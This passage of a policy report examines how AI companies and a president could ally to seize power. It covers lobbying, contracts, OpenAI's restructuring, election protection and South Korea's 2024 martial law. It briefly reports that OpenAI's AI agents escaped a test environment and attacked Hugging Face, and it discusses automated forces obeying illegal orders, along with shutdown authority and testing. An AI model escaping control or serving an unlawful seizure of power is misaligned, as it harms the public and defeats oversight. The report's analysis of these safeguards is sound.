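| Lobbyists who reported working on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 | +168% |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% | |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | +237% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | +265% |

The last row counts pairs of lobbyist and client, because many companies hire the same lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

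These numbers are good evidence that business interest in AI policy has grown very fast, but weaker evidence for Tanglis and O'Grady's conclusion that the lobbyists have throttled federal regulation. The count includes every lobbyist with even one mention of AI in a year, and most of them also work on other subjects. The search also misses people who lobbied on data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure" on the form.

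Counting AI lobbyists is of little help in finding an alliance between a company and the president, since the companies closest to a president may need the fewest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 30 or so clients with the most AI lobbyists, but Netflix and Walmart are. The law generally treats people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so the count leaves out a chief executive who occasionally phones the president.

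### Contracts for a dollar

The Revolving Door Project, which monitors business influence on the executive branch, has kept a list of government AI deals since early in Trump's second term. The list, *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), sorts press reports and official documents by agency, with a short comment on each. It is not meant to be a representative sample, and its comments are openly hostile to the administration. Its entries range from software that transcribes hearings to systems that plan deportations. It is most useful as a chronology, because it gathers in one place the contracts, appointments and personal investments that different reporters uncovered.

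The entries include several kinds of tie:

- In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic, it made deals with seven other suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.
- OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to civilian agencies for $1 for a year, and xAI charged 42 cents.
- The president appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA, Marc Andreessen and other technology leaders to a council that advises the White House on science.
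- The government started a two-year programme to hire 1,000 technology specialists, with Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI providing speakers and mentors.

Even the cheapest contracts may deserve scrutiny. The $1 deals would be at the bottom of a spending database sorted by size, although they could make hundreds of thousands of officials dependent on one company's model. They may also be an ordinary way to win customers. A watchdog could tell the difference later by checking whether an agency can still change suppliers and whether the company asks for something other than money.

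The government itself publishes some information about its AI use. Its budget office requires agencies to list their uses each year, and 41 agencies reported 3,611 for 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. An earlier count of 29 agencies had found 2,987, up from 1,684 a year before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the lists give only basic details. They also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where the uses most relevant to a power grab would be.

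Agencies resist the records requests that should fill in the details. The Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE had used AI to pick rules and contracts to cancel. Its reasons included categories that do not exist in the law, such as "draft of AI prompt". A court could overrule the department, but the Freedom of Information Act would not help with records held only by a private company. Federal spending databases omit classified contracts.

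### Favours the law permits

American conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The law does not cover the vice president or the president, who matters most in an alliance between an AI company and the government. Bribery laws do cover them, but prosecutors have to prove a corrupt exchange for an official act, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

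The Revolving Door Project cites a Daily Beast report about Trump's investments in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. His disclosure forms showed two purchases of its bonds, each worth between $250,001 and $500,000. A week later the Energy Department announced that CoreWeave had joined a government AI research programme, and the day after that Trump sold between $1 million and $5 million. If these were the same holdings, the gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than $4 million. The timing looks bad, but it does not establish that Trump chose the trades or knew about the deal.

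Companies also do politicians favours outside election campaigns. Common Wealth's *The Power Grab*, a polemic from a left-wing think tank, says that Trump raised $300 million for a White House ballroom from companies and individuals seeking political favour. Some of them had government contracts, and some had recently faced federal lawsuits. It describes a "pay-to-play" system in which the president sells access to power. A donor might just want good relations with the government, and a watchdog would need evidence of a specific exchange to prove otherwise. But such gifts could lead to an alliance between donors and the government even without a specific exchange.

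Shared staff pose a similar problem. A "special government employee" can work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping a private job, and many file financial disclosures that the public cannot see. Elon Musk had this status while leading DOGE and owning xAI. The criminal conflict-of-interest law applied to him, but enforcing it was up to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

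### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Outside groups had more success with OpenAI, because it began as a charity. A nonprofit controlled its business, and in 2024 the company set out to end that control. The Markup (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. In a December 2024 letter, Bonta's office cited OpenAI's founding documents, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Fortune reported that OpenAI needed approval from Bonta and from the attorney general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated.

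Public Citizen had argued in a series of letters to California Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a coalition of more than 50 Californian charities, foundations and labour groups filed a formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond. The coalition wanted him to halt OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit until its charitable assets, which the coalition valued at up to $300 billion, were back in nonprofit hands, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

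Two weeks later a second coalition, Not For Private Gain, wrote to both attorneys general. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, and it cared more about who would control the technology than about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The two demands could conflict, because if the nonprofit had sold its control for a generous sum, it would have had more to spend on good causes but no say over OpenAI's AI.

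OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, and in October both attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists three concessions: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California.

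The second coalition got much of what it wanted on paper, but critics say the foundation's control of the company is largely nominal. *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit that opponents of the deal published in October 2026, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise themselves. The agreement required the foundation to add one director from outside the company's board within a year, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

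The same audit describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman, Brockman and another director personally owned shares in Cerebras. These details came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which forced the company to hand over internal documents. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of AI-sceptical groups, then asked Bonta to investigate the contract, as Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee. The groups relied on evidence from a billionaire's lawyers because they could hardly have afforded to obtain it themselves.

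No one can say how much of the 2025 result the coalitions caused, because Bonta's office had started investigating before the petition and Musk was suing at the same time. The groups probably made it harder for the attorneys general to approve the original plan quietly. Taking part also had a downside, since OpenAI later sent legal demands to several of its critics.

The most useful lesson for preventing power grabs is that state attorneys general do not work for the president. They can also stay involved. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the escape of its AI agents from a test environment and their attack on another company, Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Delaware has issued a subpoena,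 according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

But outside groups would find it hard to repeat the 2025 campaign elsewhere, because Google, Meta and xAI have no controlling charity whose assets an attorney general must protect. The three concessions in Bonta's statement also would not stop OpenAI from giving a president special access to its systems.

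### How South Africa exposed an alliance

The best-documented recent alliance between a head of state and a private business is that of Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president from 2009 to 2018, and the Gupta brothers, whose companies won work from state enterprises. In March 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the Guptas had offered him the job of finance minister. South Africans call such private control over government decisions "state capture".

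A group of Catholic priests and an opposition leader complained to the Public Protector, an official who investigates misconduct independently of the president. Thuli Madonsela, who held the post, used phone records to show that the head of the state power company had often been near the Guptas' home. Her report called for a judicial inquiry. In 2017 journalists published a large cache of emails leaked from the Guptas' businesses, and a court ordered Zuma to set up the inquiry. Zuma's party forced him out in February 2018. He and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

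Corruption Watch, Transparency International's South African chapter, went to court over a weak enforcer. Zuma had paid the chief prosecutor about 17 million rand to leave office and had appointed a replacement. Corruption Watch and two other groups challenged this, and three years later, in 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled both the payoff and the new appointment invalid. American groups facing a paralysed FEC can also go to court. If the commission has not acted on a complaint after 120 days, the group that filed it can sue the commission. If the commission then fails to comply with a court ruling within 30 days, the group can sue the alleged violator directly. The Campaign Legal Center has used this route, but these lawsuits do not fill the empty seats on the commission.

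The case gives some hope that alliances depending on many people can be broken. Jonas refused an offer and spoke about it publicly, someone leaked the emails, and the governing party withdrew its support. But an AI company and a president might need far fewer people to carry out a bargain. Even in South Africa, Zuma did not resign until nearly two years after Jonas's statement.

### Which rules would give early warning

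American disclosure rules would probably reveal signs of a friendly relationship between a president and an AI company within a few months, but would be much less likely to reveal what the two had agreed to.

| Source | What it would show | How soon | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super PAC reports | Donations to the president's political allies | Within about seven months, faster near elections | Gifts to nonprofits and to projects such as the ballroom |
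| President's trading reports | Investments in AI companies | Within 45 days of a trade | Exact sums and who made the decision |
| Federal contract data | Suppliers and prices | Usually within weeks, but about 90 days for the Pentagon | Classified contracts and most terms of use |
| AI use inventories | Civilian agencies' uses of AI | Once a year | Military and intelligence uses |
| Lobbying reports | Hired lobbyists and their subjects | Every three months | An executive's own talks with the president |

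The super PAC and trading reports are the most useful of these, because they list the president's benefactors and investments. They would be more useful alongside a record of the president's meetings. European commissioners must publish their meetings with lobbyists, normally within two weeks, and Transparency International's Brussels office compiles the entries in a searchable database. The United States has no such rule for the president, and in 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that the public has no right to most White House visitor records under the Freedom of Information Act.

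A rule about contract terms would show more directly what companies and the government have agreed to. The public learned of Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude because the company refused to drop them and the dispute became public. A company that agreed to drop such limits would have no reason to announce it. Congress could require agencies to publish the restrictions in every AI contract, and any later changes to them, while keeping operational details secret. A president could evade the rule by classifying the contract, but the congressional committees that oversee classified spending would then have a reason to ask why.

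## Election-protection groups

A president allied with an AI company can still lose the next election if people can vote freely and officials count the votes honestly. Election-protection groups work to secure both. Unlike most other democracy organizations, they also know years in advance when their work will matter most.

### From voter hotlines to transition plans

The best-known American programme is Election Protection, a coalition led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Voters who find their registration missing or their polling station closed can call a hotline, where a trained volunteer explains their rights and passes serious problems to lawyers. The lawyers can phone the county or ask a judge to keep the polls open later. Many similar calls from one area may also reveal a wider problem, such as robocalls giving the wrong election date.

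Observers watch the voting in person. In many American states, only parties and candidates can send watchers inside, so volunteers from groups such as Common Cause often work outside polling places. In other countries where people distrust the official count, observers have also collected results from polling stations to calculate the national result themselves. In Chile in 1988, while the government was still delaying the official figures, independent counts showed that General Augusto Pinochet had lost a plebiscite on staying in power.

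Other groups support the people who run elections. In a 2024 Brennan Center survey, 38% of local election officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. The Election Official Legal Defense Network finds free lawyers for officials who face such treatment.

Lawsuits filed before the vote are mostly about rules, such as a federal law that bars states from removing voters from the rolls in bulk within 90 days of a federal election. Lawsuits filed afterwards may be about certification, officials' formal confirmation of the results. In 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they complied within a week.

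Finally, groups plan for an incumbent who loses and refuses to leave office. They prepare legal papers and public statements, run scenario exercises, and press for clearer rules. Protect Democracy supported the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which confirms that the vice president cannot reject a state's electoral votes.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The groups' work on AI has centred on deceptive ads and on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people doing or saying things they never did. Much of this work began before the 2024 presidential election. PolitiFact counted sixteen states that passed laws on AI in campaigns. Many of the laws require labels on synthetic media close to an election.

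In 2026 the Brennan Center tested whether six chatbots would spread election falsehoods or help create them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. The Brennan Center also asked for deceptive pictures, such as a dumpster full of ballots, and found serious gaps in the chatbots' safeguards.

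The best data on AI ads come from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. The project looked for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed up news reports of AI ads, and checked other ads for signs of AI. It took spending estimates from the tracking company AdImpact. The table combines three of the project's counts. Two are from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The third is from an October release that Greenwood (2026) describes in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

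| Count published in | Ads found | Estimated spending | Share without an AI disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | not reported |
| September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 73% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. In the October count, 81% of the ads came from Republican advertisers and 12% from Democrats.

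After the election, Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total, citing Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter. Deck does not explain how the total was calculated, but it is plausible given how fast Wesleyan's totals were rising in the autumn. It would be only about 1.6% of all political ad spending in the cycle, based on a CNBC figure quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026).

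These figures cover much more than deepfakes. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that campaigns also use AI in place of stock footage, for instance to show a handshake. Wesleyan's researchers say their totals are certainly too low, because they cannot always tell whether an ad used AI. Their method may also understate the share of AI ads that are unlabelled, since labelled ones are much easier to find.

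A missing label can be legal, because no federal law requires one and Greenwood counts only 30 states that do. Even where a law exists, campaigns may ignore it. A video for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, showed AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani chatting in a park. Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that the video never mentioned AI, although New York requires campaigns to disclose it. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

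### Did AI change any votes?

Generative AI probably changed few election outcomes in 2024. The Social Science Research Council concluded that many of the feared threats did not appear in large volumes, and that generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections.

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI-generated ads sway voters is mostly circumstantial. In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran an ad with a fake James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon, but Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and reports heavy Republican losses across the country. These results make it unlikely that AI ads are decisive, but the ads could still have won Paxton some votes, or lost him some if voters disliked them.

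The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* suggests that the effects are likely to be small because voters already see so many messages that one more makes little difference, whether or not AI produced it. A fake might matter more where little other information is available. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026), a political scientist in Chile, gives the example of Slovakia in 2023, where a fabricated recording of a liberal politician discussing vote-rigging circulated days before a close election. Altman says only that it may have swayed the result.

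Conversations with AI look more persuasive than ads. In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and effects in Canada and Poland were larger. However, participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which many voters would not do.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that chatbots correctly answered most questions about when, where and how to vote about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If each adult who used a chatbot this way had asked one such question, roughly one American adult in 200 would have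 received a wrong answer. Those errors could change the result of a very close race, but only if they fell mainly on one side's voters.

### Is deepfake work a distraction?

A leader who can stop the vote count does not need to deceive voters with fake videos. New laws requiring labels on AI-generated political ads would not stop such a leader, and campaigns already ignore some of the existing ones. Election groups have limited staff, so the more seriously they take the risk of an AI-enabled power grab, the harder it is to justify focusing most of their AI work on ads.

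The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) draws on an analysis published by Just Security to argue that deception itself is a major threat to the midterms. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues instead that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake. This seems more relevant to power grabs, because a leader could dismiss real footage of soldiers seizing ballots.

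Some work on deepfakes would therefore be useful preparation, especially if it gives voters and officials a trusted way to check what is happening. Bode and Groome report that there is a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials, and that many officials lack the time and skills to use AI tools. Groups that close this gap now would already have contacts during a larger crisis.

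Chatbot testing could also prepare groups for a more serious threat, such as a company allied with the president making its chatbot give worse voting information in districts that favour the opposition. Testers could ask the same questions from different places and compare the answers. If accuracy fell from 94% to 90% in the targeted districts, asking about 700 questions there and 700 elsewhere would give them an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Testers would need to look like ordinary voters, because a more capable system might recognize them and give them accurate answers.

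Work on deepfakes probably helps when it builds trusted channels or testing skills. Campaigns for ad labels are worthwhile for other reasons, but they do little to stop a power grab.

### When a leader will not accept defeat

States and counties run American elections, with equipment from several vendors, so a president could not take over the count simply by giving federal AI systems an order. But a president could use AI to search federal records for voters to challenge or officials to investigate. This is a realistic worry, because in the Social Security case a DOGE employee agreed to share data with a group that wanted to overturn election results.

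| Method | What it could do against such a leader | Whose cooperation it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotlines | Reveal false messages and wrongly removed voters | Voters who notice, and county staff who fix the problem |
| Observers and audits | Show that the reported result is wrong | Officials who give access and protect the ballots |
| Support for officials | Keep independent people in their jobs | Officials willing to resist pressure |
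| Lawsuits | Stop purges and compel certification | Judges, and officials who obey them |
| Transition plans | Help people refuse to support an illegal stay in office | Legislators, police and soldiers |

Audits of paper ballots are the most reliable safeguard, because they can expose a false count without anyone having to trust or understand the software. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and compare them with the reported result. They keep drawing until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. With a 5% risk limit, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit.

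The audits can be small, even in a state with millions of voters. In a two-candidate race, one standard method requires checking about 600 ballots on average if the winner really has 55% of the vote, and about 15,000 if the winner has 51%. Ordinary citizens can do this work and watch each other do it. Counting software that secretly favoured a leader would not help them much in a state that audits every important race this way, but only some states require such audits.

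Someone also has to keep the ballots safe. In January 2026, FBI agents seized the 2020 election ballots from Fulton County, Georgia. If agents seized a future election's ballots before an audit was complete, the audit could no longer settle who had won.

Using several vendors also helps, as long as their systems are independent. Counties that buy from different companies could still rely on the same AI model to check signatures or maintain voter rolls, and an error or hidden instruction in that model could then affect all of them. Election-protection groups could ask counties to disclose which models their vendors use and to keep staff who can do the work without those models.

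Transition plans are the most vulnerable to automation. In January 2021, all ten living former US defence secretaries warned publicly that the armed forces had no role in deciding an election. Their statement could influence officers who cared about the law or feared prosecution, but it would have no effect on machines that simply obeyed the commander-in-chief.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

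South Korea survived a self-coup attempt because many people refused to cooperate with it. Just before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Troops went to the Assembly. They also went to the National Election Commission, because Yoon suspected that its computer systems were vulnerable to fraud.

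The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Lawmakers rushed to the building, and some climbed the fence because police had blocked the gates. Staff piled furniture against the doors to keep the soldiers out. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. They included 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on December 14, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

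Several officials made the vote possible or limited what the soldiers did:

- Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters by about 40 minutes, because nobody had told them what the flight was for.
- Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak did not do it. Yoon denied giving such an order.
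- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told reinforcements to stop before crossing a bridge to the Assembly.
- Military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers, and officers on their way to take them stalled.

Thousands of ordinary citizens also gathered outside the Assembly, and some stood in front of military vehicles. The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly could act so quickly because these citizens resisted and because soldiers and police officers were reluctant to carry out their orders.

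The night also supports Persily's concern. Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader, recalled that when his wife showed him a video of the declaration, he told her it had to be a deepfake. Once he knew it was real, he livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to join him there. People might have responded more slowly if they had stopped believing online video.

### Who would refuse if machines did the work?

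If the forces had been automated, most of the officials on that list would have had no decision to make. An air-traffic system might have cleared a military flight immediately, and robots could have sealed the Assembly before enough members arrived. The lawmakers would still have had the right to vote, but they had only about two and a half hours to reach the chamber and do so.

The people who design, buy and test the machines would have to determine in advance which orders the machines refuse. A general instruction to follow the law might not be enough. South Korea's president has the power to declare martial law, and the police who blocked the gates could cite a military decree. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule the declaration unlawful. A machine at the gate would have needed legal guidance within minutes, and that guidance might have come from the president's own lawyers.

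A narrower rule would be easier to apply: no automated system may stop legislators from meeting, or take ballots and counting equipment from election officials, whoever gives the order. The rule would need exceptions, since a building might be on fire or a person might pose as a legislator, but they would have to be written carefully because a leader could exploit a broad exception for emergencies. Election lawyers are well placed to help write the rule because they know which steps in a count or a transfer of power are easiest to block.

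People would also need separate legal authority to switch the machines off. In South Korea, the speaker of the Assembly would have been a natural choice to hold it, since the president must lift martial law when the Assembly demands it. A shutdown switch would be dangerous, because whoever held it could disable the country's defences. It would also have to work even if the president tried to revoke the speaker's access.

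Testers could check the rule much as the Brennan Center checked chatbots, by giving a system many versions of a forbidden order and recording what it does. But outsiders would need permission to test an army's systems, which they don't need for a public chatbot. The legislature would have to require the army to give testers access, and bar the president from revoking it, before a crisis begins.

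## What these organizations work on now, and what they believe about AI

Getting a legislature to order outside tests of military AI could take years, and an organization will pay for that work only if its staff and donors believe the danger is real. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) gives the best available evidence on what people in this field believe. The Packard Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, commissioned the study, which draws on interviews with 40 people in the summer and fall of 2025.

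### Who took part

About a quarter of the 40 worked for funders, such as the Ford, MacArthur and Knight foundations. Most of the rest were researchers, advocates, or people who help governments use technology. Three came from the Brennan Center, but none from the ACLU, EFF, Protect Democracy, Transparency International or Common Cause. Erica Chenoweth, who studies nonviolent resistance, took part, but no specialist on coups did.

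Shevin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaned heavily towards funders concerned with nearer-term risks. It included no venture capitalists, no "accelerationists" (people who want AI development to go faster), and only a few people aligned with the Trump administration. The quotations are anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a remark came from a civil-liberties lawyer or a foundation executive.

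### What they worried about

Corporate power came up in almost every part of the interviews. Participants worried that six to eight companies control the chips, data and computing power that AI needs, and spend heavily on lobbying. Many also talked about automated decisions on welfare benefits and jobs, and about fake content that leaves people unsure what to believe. About one in five mentioned data centres as an issue that could mobilize local communities.

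They were more hopeful about AI in government. Several thought it could help agencies manage rules that have become too complicated for their staff. Nobody opposed all regulation. Most wanted stronger privacy law, more openness about how AI is used, limits on uses such as police face recognition, and a right to appeal against important automated decisions.

Fewer than 10% of the 40 people sampled, so three at most, gave priority to "superintelligent" or "runaway" AI. Most of the others were concerned about how many decisions people already hand over to AI that is far from superintelligent.

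Few participants raised national security unprompted. Those who discussed it worried about surveillance, autonomous weapons and rivalry between countries. Some were more afraid of private groups than of governments. One thought it very plausible that within two years anyone would be able to assemble a swarm of armed drones, and wanted to strengthen the state against anyone who might do so. Strengthening the state could make a power grab easier, because a president could misuse the new powers.

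A few remarks came close to the subject of AI-enabled power grabs, though none of the published quotations mentions a coup. One participant pointed out that legislators wrote many laws, such as those on speeding, on the assumption that most offenders would go unpunished. This person thought that enforcing every such law completely could become "very totalitarian". Rozenshtein makes much the same point about presidents and automated enforcement. Another participant feared that a small, homogeneous group would use AI to concentrate power at the expense of most Americans.

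### The "missing middle"

Participants described technology work as cut off from the rest of the pro-democracy field. One funder complained that technology sits "over here, siloed", and that technologists and their funders have few links with pro-democracy groups. Another said funders had long understood democracy too narrowly, as voting rights and secure elections. A third participant, who had studied why democracy movements keep losing, found the movements extremely reluctant to use AI.

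One participant said there was a "missing middle" of people who both expect AI to change everything and work on democracy. In this account, most people who expect such drastic change work on existential risks, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, while most people who work on ethics and fairness think AI isn't very good. The same participant listed problems that would remain even if AI never escaped human control, and the first was that it might help authoritarians.

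AI-enabled power grabs fall into this gap because worrying about them requires believing both that AI could soon replace soldiers and officials and that the people giving the orders are a danger. AI safety groups tend to hold the first belief and democracy organizations the second.

The study's appendix gives a rough picture of the same divide. Only four of the more than 130 organizations it lists appear under "Safety & Systemic Risk". The true number is higher, because several groups that study advanced AI appear under other headings. EFF, CDT and the Brennan Center are on the list, while the ACLU, Protect Democracy and Transparency International are not. Shevin and colleagues built the list from recommendations and do not present it as complete, so the missing groups may be absent only because nobody suggested them.

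### Why the 10% figure needs care

The figure does not reliably estimate the share of people at democracy organizations who worry about advanced AI. The sample of 40 was not random, and it included only one of the eight organizations named as examples at the start of this report. Even in a random sample, three people out of 40 would be consistent with a true share from about 2% to 20%. Ordinary staff at such organizations probably think about advanced AI even less than these specialists do, but that is a guess.

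The figure also measures the wrong belief for this report, because someone can dismiss the idea of runaway AI and still fear a president who has obedient AI. Shevin and colleagues did not publish a count of people who hold that view.

The authors also have close ties to the field. Two of them work for Packard, and Shevin sits on the board of TechTonic Justice, which had a staff member among the participants. Still, the participants were well placed to know whether technology and democracy groups talk to each other. The study is good evidence that the divide exists, but weak evidence of how many people are on each side.

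### Carnegie's map of the field

George and Klaus (2026) surveyed the same field in *AI and Democracy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They used interviews and published material, and sorted the work into four areas.

| Area | An example |
| --- | --- |
| Elections and campaigns | Chatbots that answer basic questions from voters |
| Citizens' input into policy | Engaged California, which uses AI to analyse what residents tell the state |
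| Government services | Singapore's "Ask Jamie", which handles questions for more than 90 agencies |
| Social cohesion, rights and economic conditions | Groups that test AI systems for bias |

Policymakers lead some of this work, and politicians, civil-society groups and technology companies lead the rest. George and Klaus think projects led by policymakers or companies tend to have larger and quicker effects because they have more resources. George and Klaus also call the field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". Many projects are small pilots, and many of the people running them don't describe what they do as democracy work.

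Much of this activity aims to use AI to improve democracy, which is a different task from stopping someone who wants to end it. George and Klaus cover repression, including reports that China used emotion-detection software against Uyghurs and that Iran used face recognition against women's protests, but those governments were already authoritarian. The paper largely excludes security and geopolitics, so it contains little about who commands military AI.

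Both studies describe the field as fragmented, but they are not independent. Packard also paid for the Carnegie research, and Carnegie's president was one of the 40 people in the Packard study.

### The case for putting present harms first

In 2013 Michigan introduced an automated system, MiDAS, to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. Shevin and colleagues describe how it falsely accused tens of thousands of people over the next two years. The state's auditor checked a large sample of the system's fraud findings and found that about 93% were wrong. The state seized people's tax refunds and took money from their wages before they had a realistic chance to object. It later reversed many of the findings and agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

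This is the kind of case that persuades many advocates to work on present harms. The auditor could count the errors, so nobody had to accept a forecast. The victims were identifiable and had lost money, so they could show standing, unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who could not prove that anyone had spied on them. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the victims' due-process claim against state officials to proceed. Each ruling like this could make it harder for the next official who misuses an automated system to claim qualified immunity.

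Present harms also attract public support. In a Carnegie survey from summer 2025, 57% of Californians were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections. ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) describes residents objecting to AI-powered cameras, students protesting against surveillance in schools, and a coalition demanding a pause in building large data centres. One township had spent almost $60,000 of its opioid settlement money on licence-plate readers. Meetings about issues like these may well attract people who would never attend one about superintelligence.

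The ACLU of New Jersey is also suspicious of the motives behind talk of catastrophe. It warns that companies profit from AI while stressing even "the world-ending potential of their own products", and that this distracts from the inequality and rights violations AI is already making worse. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes how such talk might help companies. It can make their products sound powerful and their executives seem like the only people who can control them. It can also let companies call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. Academics and activists who repeat the warnings may serve the companies' interests without meaning to.

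Finally, the older problems are far from solved. One of Packard's participants said that legal solutions to algorithmic bias were still at an early stage, and that there was an attempt to dismantle disparate-impact law, which lets people challenge discriminatory results without proving intent. A civil-rights group that moved its lawyers from these problems to a future danger might lose legal protections that would be hard to win back.

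### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms has several parts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates them in the case of technology executives. Critics would have to show that executives dominate the policy debate, that they do so because of talk of existential risk, and that their dominance takes attention away from current harms. The paper accepts that executives who push for self-regulation could have this effect, but questions other parts of the argument. For example, companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

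*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experimental research by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. The review points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That gap is serious because money a foundation grants to one group can't go to another, even if people can worry about both kinds of harm.

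There is also less reason to suspect companies' motives over power grabs than over runaway AI. A company may benefit if people think its product is almost too powerful to control, but it gains much less if they think its own chief executive might plant secret loyalties in that product, especially when the proposed remedies include outside auditors and security that binds the chief executive. The industry is also divided about safety rules, as the two super PAC networks' fight over Alex Bores showed. Still, a company could use fear of rivals' power grabs to argue that only it should have the strongest systems.

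### What has changed since the interviews

Later results have weakened some of the doubts from 2025, such as one participant's statement that "AI is not a proven technology". The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Progress was even faster on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

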